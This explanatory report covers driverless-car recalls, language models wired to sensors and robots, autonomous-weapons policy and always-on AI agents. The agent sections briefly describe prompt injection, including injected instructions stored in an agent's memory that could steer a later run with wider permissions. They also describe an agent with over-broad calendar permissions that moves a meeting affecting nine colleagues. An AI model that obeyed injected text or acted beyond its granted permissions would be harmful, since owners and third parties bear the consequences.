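Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in any of the closed-lane incidents in the November recall. Police crash records do not show how often people drive into closed lanes without hitting anything, so there is no human benchmark. The DMV could still see that the same mistake had continued after Waymo tried to fix it. In June Waymo decided for itself when its cars were ready to return, but this time it has to convince the DMV first. Philip Koopman, an expert on autonomous vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon, called that a firmer response than regulators usually give.

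### What remote staff can do

A Waymo car can request help when its software has low confidence about what to do. It might send a member of staff live camera views and a question, such as whether a row of cones closes the lane ahead. The person can answer, recommend a lane or suggest a path. The software continues to steer and brake, and it can reject the suggestion. This is called remote assistance, to distinguish it from remote driving, in which a person controls the car from a distance.

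In February 2026 Waymo told the US Senate that it had about 70 remote assistance staff on duty at any time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars. That is about one person for every 43 cars, so nobody is watching most of them. The arrangement works because cars rarely need help at the same time. Reimer argues that companies should be more open about these staff, and he prefers to call the cars "highly automated" rather than autonomous.

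On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark over a large area. Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, though a car sometimes requested confirmation from staff before crossing. Waymo said that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but that requests came in faster than staff could answer them. Cars waiting for a reply blocked traffic, and Waymo suspended the service until the next day.

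Suppose 70 people each take 30 seconds to answer a question, so together they can answer 140 a minute. If 1,000 cars ask at once, the last one waits about seven minutes, and if more than 140 new questions arrive every minute, the queue keeps growing. Hiring more people would help, but a company would have to pay them to sit idle on almost all other days. Waymo instead began giving its cars information about power cuts so that they would need fewer checks to cross junctions where the traffic lights were out.

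That solution has a drawback, because each check gave a person a chance to catch a mistake. But a check is useful only if the car can wait safely for the answer. At 65 miles per hour, a car covers about 290 metres in ten seconds. In that time, somebody would have to notice the request, look at the video, understand a scene they had never seen and reply. Bainbridge described the same difficulty for plant operators who had to take over without knowing what the plant had just been doing.

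A driverless car therefore has to handle emergencies by itself. Remote staff can help once it has slowed down or stopped, which is why the June software's lower speed in suspected construction zones mattered. They can also talk to the emergency services. Under new California rules, companies must respond to calls from police and firefighters within 30 seconds, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. A car at freeway speed would travel nearly 900 metres in that time.

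### One fault in every car

Waymo's cars have needed many recalls despite having few injury crashes. This is partly because thousands of them run nearly the same software and can all make the same mistake, while human drivers make different mistakes from one another.

Suppose 4,000 people drive towards a confusing road closure, and each has a 1 in 4,000 chance of misreading it. On average, one of them will drive into the closure. Now suppose 4,000 identical cars approach it instead, and there is a 1 in 4,000 chance that their software misreads closures of that kind. The average is still one car, but nearly every time none drives in, and in the rare case when the software is wrong, all of them do. Road workers who might be able to dodge one car could not dodge a stream of them.

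Waymo's closed-lane incidents came in groups, with five on one day in April and seven on one day in May, although cars arrive at different times and in different traffic and so do not all behave identically. A person who saw the car in front drive into a construction site would probably not follow it, but Waymo's cars had no reliable safeguard against doing so.

The clearest example of a shared fault began with a software release dated 20 August 2025. Waymo's cars already had a feature to keep them from blocking buses. The release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. As a result, a car that had stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus, and drove on. The law requires drivers to wait because children may be crossing.

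According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo installed the release widely in mid-September, and the first known incident happened on 22 September. Waymo eventually recalled 3,067 cars. Police had issued 12 citations, but no car had hit anyone, so injury counts would not have revealed the problem.

As with the freeway closures, two sensible rules conflicted and the car followed the wrong one. It should avoid holding up a bus, but it should also stay still while children may be crossing. Engineers can test each rule separately and still miss a situation in which they conflict.

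Sharing software also has a large advantage, because a company can correct every car faster than any government could teach every human driver. Once Waymo had a correction for the school bus fault, it updated every car in 12 days. After an empty car drove into flood water on a 40-mile-per-hour road in April 2026, Waymo responded the same day by restricting where and when the whole fleet could drive. It later recalled 3,791 cars because of that one incident.

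However, a faulty correction also reaches every car. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened an inquiry in November 2026 into whether the school bus update had failed. Most of the violations NHTSA is examining happened after Waymo said the update was in place.

Claims Journal also describes the second November recall, which followed a collision at a junction where a police officer was directing traffic. The car had followed the officer's signals until something briefly blocked its view of the officer. Waymo had finished updating its cars by 6 November, before it filed the recall.

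Releasing software to a few cars first can limit the damage from a faulty update, and Waymo installed the school bus correction in stages. But a small group of cars may not meet an unusual situation before the rest of the fleet gets the update. Companies and regulators can find some of these faults earlier by counting each software release's near misses, such as passed school buses and entries into closed lanes.

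## Language models gain cameras, live data and robot bodies, from 2023

The software in a driverless car learns one job from data collected for it, whereas a language model learns from text on almost every subject. The first language models had no sensors and could only answer what people typed. From 2023, engineers connected language models to cameras, live data and robots, hoping to reuse what the models had learned about the world.

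A language model converts each token, which is a word or piece of a word, into a long list of numbers called a vector, then calculates which token should come next. A photograph or a pulse reading has to be converted into tokens or vectors before the model can use it, and every conversion method loses some information.

### Encoders, written readings and tools

An encoder is a neural network that turns a picture, a sound or a sensor recording into vectors like those a language model uses for words. It typically cuts a picture into small squares and produces a vector for each. *Sensor2Text* (2024) describes a similar arrangement for wearable sensors. Its encoder combines readings from several of them into one vector, and a language model uses that vector and the user's question to write an answer.

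An encoder keeps the features that were useful in training and may drop the rest. Software often shrinks images before encoding them to save computing time. If it shrinks a photograph from 4,000 pixels wide to 1,000, lettering 12 pixels high becomes 3 pixels high, which is too small to read. People cannot tell what is missing by inspecting the vector that the encoder produces. Encoders also need a lot of training data, which is plentiful for photographs but scarce for wearable sensors. *Sensor2Text* reduces the amount of sensor data needed by reusing what a model had learned from images.

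A simpler method is to write the readings as text in the prompt. This works with any language model, and a person can check exactly what the model received. But long recordings take up too much space, so developers use fewer readings and round them off, which makes the answers worse, according to *AutoIOT* (2025). Sending the readings to a company's servers also adds delay and exposes private data.

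A model can also fetch data through tools. The developer gives it a list of tools, such as one that looks up the weather, with a description of each. The model cannot run a tool itself, so it writes a request in a set format. The program around it carries out the request and adds the result to the model's input.

At first, developers had to connect each AI application to each service separately. Connecting ten applications to 20 services could take 200 pieces of software. In November 2024 the AI company Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for these connections. Each application and each service now needs to support the protocol only once, so the same network takes 30 pieces of software. An application can request a list of available tools from any connected service, whether the service is a calendar, a database or a set of temperature sensors.

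A tool returns only the data its developer chose to make available, and that data may be out of date by the time the model acts on it. The model also has to request the right data. Text from outside can also contain a prompt injection, which the model wrongly treats as an instruction.

### A day of readings from a watch

Suppose a watch measures its wearer's heart rate once a second and acceleration in three directions 50 times a second. In a day it records 86,400 heart rates and nearly 13 million acceleration values. At 3:10 a.m., while the wearer is lying still, their heart rate jumps from 55 to 140 beats per minute for 90 seconds. They go for a run in the afternoon, and that evening they ask an assistant whether anything unusual happened.

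If the assistant receives the readings as text, an app first has to condense them. It might turn the acceleration values into step counts and average the heart rate over each hour. The average for the hour after 3 am is

(90 × 140 + 3,510 × 55) / 3,600 = 57 beats per minute.

The prompt then contains a heart rate of 57 and no steps, which is normal for someone asleep. Averaging over each minute would preserve the jump, but the prompt would need 1,440 heart rates instead of 24. Neither version could reveal an irregular heartbeat, because the watch had already reduced the individual beats to a rate.

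An encoder could turn the day's minute-by-minute figures into a few hundred vectors. If it had learned from enough recordings, it could recognise the run from the way heart rate and movement rose together, without anyone writing a rule for running. The vectors are less certain to preserve the jump at night. If the training descriptions covered exercise and sleep but never mentioned a brief jump at rest, training would have done little to make the encoder preserve it.

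With tools, the assistant could request the day's highest heart rate, find that it came during the run, and stop there. It would do better to write a short program that searches all 86,400 readings for a fast heart rate without movement. *AutoIOT* similarly has the language model write a program that runs on the user's own equipment, so the raw data stays there at full resolution and developers can check the code. Such a program would find the jump, but only if the model had written it to look for one.

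### How well models interpret sensor readings

Xu, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Penetrative AI*, tested the text method on 165 recordings from a smartphone. Android's step counter reduced ten seconds of acceleration data, or 6,000 values, to one line giving steps per minute. The prompt also listed the number of satellites in view and the names of nearby Wi-Fi networks. OpenAI's GPT-4 always correctly identified whether the person was moving. It was 88 per cent accurate on whether they were indoors, and 94 per cent after the researchers added expert advice and a worked example. It also inferred from Wi-Fi names such as "EastPointCity" that one person was probably in a shopping centre in Hong Kong.

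A harder test used recordings of the heart's electrical activity. The researchers cut the readings from 360 a second to 72, rounded them to whole numbers and asked the models to find the heartbeats in five seconds of data. Missing one beat lowers the estimated heart rate by 12 beats per minute.

GPT-4's heart-rate estimates were off by an average of 1.56 beats per minute when the prompt included step-by-step instructions and one worked example. The error rose to 4.80 with a second worked example, and was about 82 when the prompt only described a heartbeat. The lowest error among five conventional programs was 3.60 on windows of the same length and 0.37 with 30 seconds of data. GPT-4 could therefore estimate heart rate, but its accuracy depended too much on the wording of the prompt for it to be reliable in an unattended heart monitor.

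*SensorLM* (Zhang, Ayush and colleagues, 2025) used an encoder and far more data, 59.7 million hours from more than 103,000 people, or about 24 days per person. People rarely write descriptions of their own heart rate, so the researchers used software to generate descriptions at three levels. For the imaginary watch wearer, a statistical description might give the average heart rate, a structural one might mention a steep rise in the afternoon, and a semantic one might identify the run.

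One way to train such a model is to make the vector for a recording similar to the vector for its description and different from those for other descriptions. The model can then recognise an activity without labelled examples by comparing a new recording with phrases such as "cycling" and choosing the closest. SensorLM outperformed earlier models at this task, at learning from a few examples and at finding recordings that matched a description. However, it can learn only connections expressed in the generated descriptions.

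A watch can detect a racing heart but not whether the cause is fear or excitement, which the wearer may know. *A Formative Study of Brief Affective Text* (2026) points out that research on these models had not tested whether people's own words add information that sensors cannot recover. It examined students' answers, typically three words long, to a question about their feelings.

Researchers have also asked models to decide what to do about sensor data as well as describe it. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *ProAgent*, first gave existing language models recordings of everyday situations and ten examples of when to help. The models often offered unneeded help and missed moments when help would have been useful. The team's own system, which combines video, sound, motion and location, was up to 27.7 per cent more accurate than the best earlier systems at predicting when someone needed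 help.

ProAgent's developers also tested how often a wearable camera needs to take pictures. Taking fewer pictures made little difference while the wearer stayed still, but the system could miss important events when the wearer was moving through changing surroundings. ProAgent therefore keeps lower-power sensors running constantly and uses them to decide when the camera should take more pictures.

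### From words to movements

In March 2023 Google introduced PaLM-E, a language model for robots. Encoders turned camera images and the robot's readings into vectors, which PaLM-E processed along with an instruction, such as to fetch a snack from a drawer. The model wrote the next step in words, such as "open the drawer", and a separate program moved the arm. The robot could therefore carry out only the steps it had a program for.

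RT-2, which Google DeepMind introduced that July, produced the movements itself. It was a vision-language-action model, which takes in images and instructions and outputs movement commands. Each command had eight numbers. One indicated whether to stop, six described how to move and turn the robot's hand, and the last set how far to open the gripper. RT-2 divided the range of each movement into 256 steps and represented each step by a token.

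Suppose one command can move the hand up to 10 centimetres forwards or backwards. The whole range is 20 centimetres, so each step covers about 0.8 millimetres, and moving 3 centimetres forwards corresponds to step 166. The model outputs "166" just as it would output a word. The robot's software converts it back into a movement, the camera takes another picture, and the control loop starts again.

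Google trained RT-2 on pictures and text from the web as well as recordings of robots at work. In Google's tests with unfamiliar objects and surroundings, RT-2 succeeded 62 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent for an earlier model that had learned from robot recordings alone. The web data helped RT-2 identify what to pick up, but it did not teach the robot new ways of moving. The largest version was slow, issuing only one to three commands a second.

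Later models follow the same principle. Google built the first Gemini Robotics model by adding physical movement to the outputs of its Gemini 2.0 model, according to Google's *Gemini Robotics を発表、AI を物理世界へ*. Training still depends heavily on demonstrations. For many tasks, a person operates the robot remotely hundreds of times and engineers train a model on the recordings. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the designer of a set of robot challenges admits he underestimated this method. He had expected inserting a key or spreading peanut butter to require force sensors, but robots learned to do both with cameras alone.

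Many humanoid robots now use two models, as SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind debuts Gemini Robotics 2 model series for humanoid robots* (2026) explains. One plans the task, and the other, a vision-language-action model, turns each instruction into low-level commands. Waymo's driving software divides the work in a similar way.

### Sorting car parts at Mercedes-Benz

*Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced Google DeepMind's newest vision-language-action model on 10 November. DeepMind tested the model on more than 200 tasks in the laboratory. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) gives some of the success rates.

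| Task | Earlier model | Gemini Robotics 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up pastries with tongs | 5% | 100% |
| Close the lid of a toolbox | 0% | 93% |
| Take down a hanging mug and put it on a table | 29% | 75% |
| Untie a ribbon bow | 0% | 70% |
| Sweep rubbish into a dustpan | 0% | 52% |
| Fold trousers | 0% | 40% |

DeepMind also tried the model on working production lines at Mercedes-Benz plants in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. Apptronik's humanoid robot, Apollo 2, picked metal brackets out of bulk bins and put them into containers in the order the line needed them. A planning model, Gemini Robotics ER, kept track of the job while Gemini Robotics 2.5 controlled the arms and hands. The robot succeeded 96 per cent of the time.

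This is good evidence that a general robot model can do useful work outside a laboratory. Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, said the model had improved greatly after only a few weeks of extra training and lost little performance when moved to the real line. Loose metal parts are also harder to handle than parts in fixed positions, which industrial robots have handled for decades.

DeepMind did not disclose the number of attempts, the length of the trial or the speed of the line, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026). If the robot made 50 attempts, a 96 per cent success rate would mean two failures, and its true success rate could easily be 90 or 99 per cent.

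Even if the figure of 96 per cent were exact, it would not show how much work was left for people. If the robot handled one part a minute and the figure applied to each part, it would fail with about 19 of the 480 parts in an eight-hour shift. A person might rarely need to step in if the robot detected each failure and tried again. But if it put the wrong bracket in a container without detecting the mistake, somebody would have to check every container or find the mistake further down the line.

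To keep the robot from hurting people, DeepMind also added a method that adjusts its movements in real time to avoid physical hazards. 智东西 reports that this raised the rate of completing tasks safely by 33 per cent near obstacles and by 43 per cent near people. These figures measure only the improvement, so they do not show how often the robot still came too close.

### When a language model controls the robot

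Engineers can give a general language model a robot's camera images and have it write the code that moves the robot, instead of training a specialized model. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested this with a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints and three-fingered hands.

Each model had five practice attempts at each of ten tasks and could keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then made ten scored attempts at each task, in scenes with different rooms, lighting and task details. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 61 of its 100 scored attempts, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 43 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol in 41.

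Success varied widely between tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded every time at playing a tune on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus and fitting a part to a cart on a conveyor, but in only 31 of its 70 attempts at the other tasks. No model got any laundry into the washing machine. In 90 attempts, the models together put only five dishes in the dishwasher rack.

The test is strong evidence that a language model can learn to operate an unfamiliar body with a little practice, because the scored scenes were new. It is weaker evidence of reliability, because a robot with a true success rate of 74 per cent would still succeed in all ten attempts about one time in 20. The test was also run in simulation, where a failed attempt can't damage anything or hurt anyone.

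Real robots have done less well so far, though they are improving quickly. The robotics company XDOF tested GPT-6.2 Astra on two-armed robots, with 30 attempts at each of 16 tasks. According to 量子位's *GPT-6.2 Astra再次暴击具身模型* (2026), the model succeeded 41.2 per cent of the time, compared with 19.6 per cent for GPT-6 Astra two months earlier. It also spread out a T-shirt, which no model had done in 143 previous attempts.

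Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports that the best language model completed 10% of the hardest tasks on another set of real robots. Each completed task took about 30 minutes and $115 of computing. Playground estimates that the success rate would rise to about 90% within a year if progress continued at the pace since September, or to about 25% at the average pace of the past two years. The estimates differ so much because two models released eight days apart accounted for most of the recent improvement.

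Extra time explains some of the difference in performance between simulated and real robots. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra up to ten times the usual number of steps in simulation. On RoboDojo, a set of tasks that often need repeated corrections, the model's success rate roughly tripled, to 81.9 per cent. It could detect a failed grasp, change its approach and try again. A real robot is less free to retry, because repeated attempts can take too long, damage the equipment or break objects that, unlike simulated ones, cannot be reset.

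In most simulations, the world also pauses while a model decides what to do. The same study built a test in which time kept passing, and the model sometimes acted on observations that were out of date. It also lost track of changes it had made, such as leaving a refrigerator open. *Robot-Use Agents* attributes the delay to slow reasoning and slow internet connections, and expects both to improve.

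Language models control robots better when another program handles the fast movements. Anthropic found earlier in 2026 that they mostly failed when they controlled a robot's joints themselves, but could complete real tasks when they supervised a controller trained in advance. Galbot Team's *Systematically Exploring the Capabilities of GPT-6 Astra as Embodied Policies* (2026) reported a similar pattern. GPT-6 Astra followed navigation instructions successfully 92 per cent of the time, but scored only 48 per cent on a set of gripping tasks, even with help from a trained robot model.

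A robot working unsupervised also has to recognise when it has failed, and GPT-6 Astra often had trouble checking whether a physical task was complete. 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* describes a simulation in which researchers removed parts of the control system. With a record of its previous actions, the model put blocks into a box in all four arrangements tested. Without the record, it succeeded in two, and in the other two it picked up the block, then kept repeating the same failed attempt to put it down.

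Specialised models are getting better at this kind of checking. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* reports that its planning model identified key moments in video with 91.3 per cent accuracy and an average timing error of 0.96 seconds. That error would hardly matter when a robot is folding a shirt, but it could make the robot overfill a cup of coffee.

### Weapons that select targets from sensor data

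Some weapons were selecting targets from sensor data long before language models existed. The US Navy's Phalanx gun, in service since 1980, uses radar to detect and track incoming missiles and can fire without a person approving each target. Israel's Harpy drone circles over an area until it detects a radar transmitter, then dives into it. A person activates each weapon, and sensor data then determines what it attacks and when.

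The case for automation is strongest in missile defence, because a ship's crew may have only seconds to respond. Fast missiles and radar transmitters also produce distinctive signals. It is much harder to tell a soldier from a civilian, or from a soldier trying to surrender, because the difference may depend on intentions that no sensor measures. Nobody can undo an attack, and an error in the targeting software could affect every weapon that uses it, like the shared faults in Waymo's cars.

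The US Defense Department's Directive 3000.09, as revised in January 2023, covers weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each attack. A commander could exercise judgment beforehand by deciding where, when and against what kind of target to use the weapon. Senior officials must review most new kinds of autonomous weapon before development and again before use.

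The United Nations has no single binding position on autonomous weapons. In 2023 its secretary-general, António Guterres, called for a treaty by 2026 to ban weapons that operate without human control and cannot comply with the laws of war, and to regulate other autonomous weapons. In December 2024 the General Assembly voted 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, to hold further consultations, but its resolutions do not bind states. The main negotiations take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, where decisions require consensus, so a single country can block an agreement.

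Many governments want a treaty to require "meaningful human control" of autonomous weapons. The United States has preferred "human judgment" and argued that the existing laws of war already apply to these weapons. A commander who activates a weapon for an hour over a particular area has exercised judgment about its use, but may have no control over an attack it makes 40 minutes later.

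## Assistants that start work on their own, from 2025

Some people hoped that AI could be useful without ever acting on its own. *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012) gave a well-known version of this idea. Holden Karnofsky, who helped run the charity recommender GiveWell, was explaining why he would not recommend an institute that wanted to give a future superintelligent machine safe goals. He thought it would be safer to build a "tool", a machine that only gave advice.

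Karnofsky's example was Google Maps. The program scores several routes on things like distance and traffic, then displays the best one, and the driver can follow it, change the settings or ignore it. He wrote that a tool and an agent both begin by calculating which action would best achieve some aim, given the data they have. The tool then explains the result to a person, whereas the agent carries out the action. In most software, calculating and acting are separate steps, so programmers could leave out the second.

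Critics objected that a tool might need to collect more data, which is a kind of action. Karnofsky replied that it could work with the data it had and recommend collecting more. People could later stop reviewing some steps, once experience had shown that those steps worked as intended.

The writer Gwern replied in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that users and competition would both favour agents. Someone who asks Google Maps for a route wants to get to the destination, preferably without driving. People who check every step also slow the work down, and this matters more as the software improves. If a program takes ten minutes to draft a document and a person takes one minute to check it, dropping the check saves 9 per cent of the time. If a better program drafts the document in six seconds, dropping the check saves 91 per cent.

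Gwern also expected agents to be more intelligent than tools, because an agent can choose which data to collect and how long to work on a problem. Gwern argued that an agent should never do worse than a tool, since it can choose not to act when acting would not help. This holds only if the agent has learned when not to act, which is hard for an assistant with access to someone's email. Gwern accepted that regulation and the fear of rare disasters might slow the shift from tools to agents.

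Gwern was largely right about what companies would build and what people would want, although some software, such as spreadsheets, still does nothing until someone opens it. The products since 2025 are much weaker evidence about safety, because Karnofsky was writing about machines far more intelligent than people.

### Starting alone and acting alone

Karnofsky's distinction is about what a program does with its conclusions, and doesn't address what starts the program. OpenAI's first products of this kind changed these two things one at a time. In January 2025, OpenAI let ChatGPT users schedule a prompt to run later or at regular intervals. The user still wrote the prompt, and the timer only determined when it ran.

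In July 2025, OpenAI gave ChatGPT its own virtual computer. *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) suggests asking it to plan a Japanese breakfast for four and buy the ingredients. The agent could carry out such tasks, but a user had to request them first.

OpenAI released Pulse in September 2025. Each night it went through the user's chat history, feedback and saved memory, chose topics to research, and prepared a set of cards to read the next morning. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Pulse* (2025), users could also connect Gmail and Google Calendar, which were off by default. With the calendar connected, Pulse might draft a meeting agenda or remind the user to buy a birthday present. It did this without being prompted, but it was still a tool in Karnofsky's sense because it only produced things to read.

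The newsletter Platformer asked how often people would want a language model to anticipate their needs. OpenAI acknowledged that Pulse could make unhelpful suggestions, such as tips for a project the user had already finished. Reading a suggestion like that wastes a few seconds.

In 2026 companies combined the two changes. Anthropic's Claude Code Routines start programming work on a schedule, on a signal from another program, or when something happens on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. Claude can then review a proposed change to the code before a human reviewer opens it. HatchWorks' *Building Agents with Claude* points out that the model and its abilities stayed the same, and the difference was "when the work starts, and who started it". Neowin's *OpenAI launches autonomous Workspace Agents in ChatGPT* reports that OpenAI's workspace agents, which teams build and share,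 can run on a schedule or answer requests in the messaging service Slack.

OpenClaw, an open-source program that became popular early in 2026, was the first always-on agent many people tried. Users run it on their own computers and talk to it through messaging apps. It starts working when a message arrives and also on a timer, by default about every half hour. OpenClaw has the same permissions on the computer as the person who launched it, so it can read, change or delete any file that person can.

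Large companies released always-on assistants of their own that year, including Google's Gemini Spark, Meta's Muse and OpenAI's Dots. Meta released Muse in the United States on 8 September and made most uses free. Muse works across its owner's apps and services and runs on a separate computer in the cloud. OpenAI launched Dots three weeks later. Each of its assistants, called a dot, also has its own cloud computer. In *Hold Off on Muse*, the security podcaster Parker (2026) advised people to wait before using Meta's assistant and suggested that both companies might have chosen cute, friendly characters to calm fears about AI.

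| Product | What starts a run | What it reads | What it may do without asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Pulse | A nightly timer | Chats, memory and feedback, plus email and calendar if connected | Suggest: it produces cards to read |
| OpenClaw | A regular timer, messages and other events | Any file its user can open, plus connected accounts | Anything its user could do on that computer, unless the user restricts it |
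| Dots | The owner's messages, scheduled checks, events in connected apps, and background research when there is no task | Connected apps, ChatGPT's memory and the web | Research with read-only access to apps; other actions depend on the owner's rules and an automatic check |

A dot can connect to more than 4,000 apps and, with permission, work directly on its owner's laptop. In late October OpenAI let some owners exchange text messages with their dots, which also send texts unprompted when they find something relevant. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) reported that on 2 December OpenAI extended Dots to the cheaper ChatGPT Plus plan and to personal subscribers in the European Economic Area, the UK and Switzerland.

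### How an always-on agent works

An always-on agent is inactive most of the time. Anthropic's *Building always-on agents* (2026), a guide for developers published in November, explains that the agent works in short stretches called runs. In each run, it receives an event, does the task, saves information about what happened and stops. Between runs, it uses no tokens, so it costs almost nothing.

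Once started, these assistants work through the same loop of tool calls as any other agent. Anthropic says always-on agents have become more practical because newer models are better at judging what the user wants and when to check in. Long tasks have also become cheaper. On one test of long programming tasks, Claude Opus 5.5 cost 78 per cent less per solved task than Opus 5, while the saving on typical work was 40 per cent.

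Five parts surround the model: an event inbox, timers, memory, permissions and an outbox.

The event inbox is a list, usually in a database, of everything that might need attention. When an email arrives or an alarm goes off, a small program called a handler adds an entry to the list. Another program, the worker, reads the entries and starts runs. Each entry stays on the list until the worker has dealt with it. If each source of events called the agent directly, two events that arrived together could start competing runs, and a crash could lose an event.

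Timers let the agent schedule its own next run, such as a check on Friday to see whether a supplier has replied. They have to be stored outside the running program. Cloudflare's *Long-running agents* warns developers that when an agent shuts down, its saved schedules survive but timers held in the program's working memory are lost. If the supplier check relied on a timer in memory and the agent shut down before Friday, the check would not run and the agent's owner would receive no error message.

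Memory carries information from one run to the next. Osmani's *Long-running Agents* explains that each new session starts blank, and quotes Anthropic's comparison with engineers who work in shifts and know nothing about the shift before. Keeping the whole history in the prompt does not solve the problem, because even a prompt that can hold a million tokens eventually fills up, and models perform worse well before that. The software therefore has to save short notes and decide which to load.

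Permissions determine which tools the agent can use and which actions need approval. The outbox handles messages to the user, so a result from a 3 am run can wait until morning.

*Autonomous agents that sleep*, by veelenga, describes another design, in which a conventional program called a controller runs all the time, stores the information and receives the events. It calls the model for one turn and records the outcome. A person who wants to change the agent's course contacts the controller, which can receive the request even while the agent is asleep.

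### An email that moves a meeting

Suppose the owner of such an agent is meeting a supplier at 2 pm on Tuesday. On Monday evening the supplier emails to ask if they can start an hour later.

The mail service notifies the handler, which adds the event to the inbox with an identification number. The worker starts a run, and the software loads some notes from memory. One records that the owner leaves at 4.15 on Tuesdays to collect a child from school. The agent reads the email, checks the calendar and finds that 3 pm to 4 pm is free.

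The owner lets the agent change the calendar but wants to approve any message to other people. So the agent moves the meeting to 3 pm and drafts a reply to the supplier. An earlier run had set a timer to send the owner a briefing at 1.30, and the agent resets it to 2.30. The outbox then sends the owner one message with the new time and the draft reply. The agent saves a note that the reply is waiting for approval, and the run ends. When the owner taps "approve", that creates another event, which starts a new run, and the agent sends the reply.

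Each part could lead to a mistake even if the model understands the email perfectly.

The mail service may send its notification twice, because services often try again when they receive no confirmation. If the agent treats both copies as requests to start an hour later, it moves the meeting to 3 pm and then to 4 pm. The inbox can prevent this by discarding any event whose ID is already on the list. But the supplier's calendar program might also send an update about the same change, with a different ID. It is safer for the agent to work out the new time once and record it as "Tuesday, 3 pm", because setting the meeting to that time twice does no harm.

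A crash can cause a similar problem. Suppose the computer fails after the agent sends the reply but before the inbox marks the event as finished. After the restart, the worker finds the unfinished event and starts again, so the supplier gets a second reply. If the outbox records each message under the number of the event that caused it, the agent can check that record before sending anything.

An outdated note in the agent's memory is harder to detect because nothing has failed. If the school now finishes at 3.30 and the note still gives the old time, the agent will accept a meeting that the owner can't attend. Dating each note helps, as does checking important facts against a live source such as the school's calendar, though only the owner knows some facts.

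When an agent's permissions are too broad, a small misjudgement can have large effects. Suppose the owner already has a meeting with nine colleagues at 3 pm. An agent that may "manage the calendar" could move that meeting to make room for the supplier, which would notify all nine colleagues. A narrower permission would let the agent move only meetings with one other person and require it to ask before moving any others.

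These mistakes matter more for an agent that wakes by itself because it runs so often. An agent that wakes every half hour runs 48 times a day, or about 17,500 times a year. If one run in 1,000 ends in a wrong action, the agent takes about 18 wrong actions a year, many of them while the owner is asleep or busy.

### Reading freely and acting with permission

OpenAI handles part of this problem by limiting what a dot can do when it has no task. The dot then looks for something useful to do, in a mode called proactive research. In this mode it can read what is in the owner's apps but cannot send messages or change anything, according to Riley (2026), in *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT*.

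This limit is strong because it does not depend on the model's judgement. Even if a dot wrongly concludes that it should cancel a subscription, it has no tool for doing so. Karnofsky's tool would have worked in much the same way, except that it would have responded only to questions.

Actions that could affect the owner's accounts or share information must pass a separate check called auto-review. A monitoring system can also pause or stop a dot over a safety concern. *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that owners can write Custom Rules that block particular actions or require approval for them. Owners can watch the work and redirect it on a page called Activity View. They must always do some jobs themselves, such as changing a password.

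One of OpenAI's demonstrations shows how research leads to action. A dot finds that its owner is working through dinner, checks the calendar and suggests two meals for delivery, with prices. The owner picks one, and the dot prepares the order but waits for approval before placing it. The dot needs only read access until it suggests the meals, and the owner makes two decisions before any money is spent.

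Read-only access still has risks. A dot has to read private messages to find anything useful in them, and some of what it reads comes from strangers. A web page or email may contain a false instruction, known as a prompt injection. The dot could not act on it during read-only research, but if the instruction was saved in the dot's memory, it might affect a later run with wider permissions. OpenAI says its protections against hidden instructions on web pages reduce this risk but do not remove it.

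Approval can also cover more than the owner intended. Since 2 December, a dot has been able to sign in to websites with its owner's saved passwords. Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026) explains that the owner approves the sign-in, and the dot then stays signed in until the session expires or the owner clears the browser's cookies. With the password manager 1Password, the model never receives the password, so it cannot reveal it. But an owner who approves a sign-in so the dot can check a train time also leaves it signed in to a site where it could change the booking. Auto-review and the owner's rules then have to prevent unwanted changes.

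Asking again for every page would close that gap but interrupt people constantly. Horvitz's 1999 rule suggests asking only when a wrong guess would do more harm than the question, which would include the dinner order and the train booking. Neither approach ensures that people read the requests carefully.

Organisations also decide what their employees' agents may do. According to OpenAI (2026), people who build its workspace agents can limit the actions available in each app, and administrators can view the agents' activity. Dots were off by default for large organisations at launch, but OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot* now lists them as on by default for eligible workplaces from 18 November, unless an administrator opts out. Some employees may therefore get an always-on agent without anyone in their organisation having decided whether they should.

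### What early users found

One early tester of Dots had forgotten to bill a publication for his work. According to Riley, the tester's dot found the omission, prepared the invoice and waited for his approval before sending it. A chatbot could hardly have done this, because the tester would have had to remember the invoice to ask about it.

Ortiz, a reporter, had been sceptical of agents and had rarely found one helpful. After setting up a dot with a few taps and giving it no other input, Ortiz began to receive notifications about things the dot had found, and called them amazing. OpenAI also uses Dots internally. When someone reports a software bug in the company's Slack, a dot immediately starts investigating.

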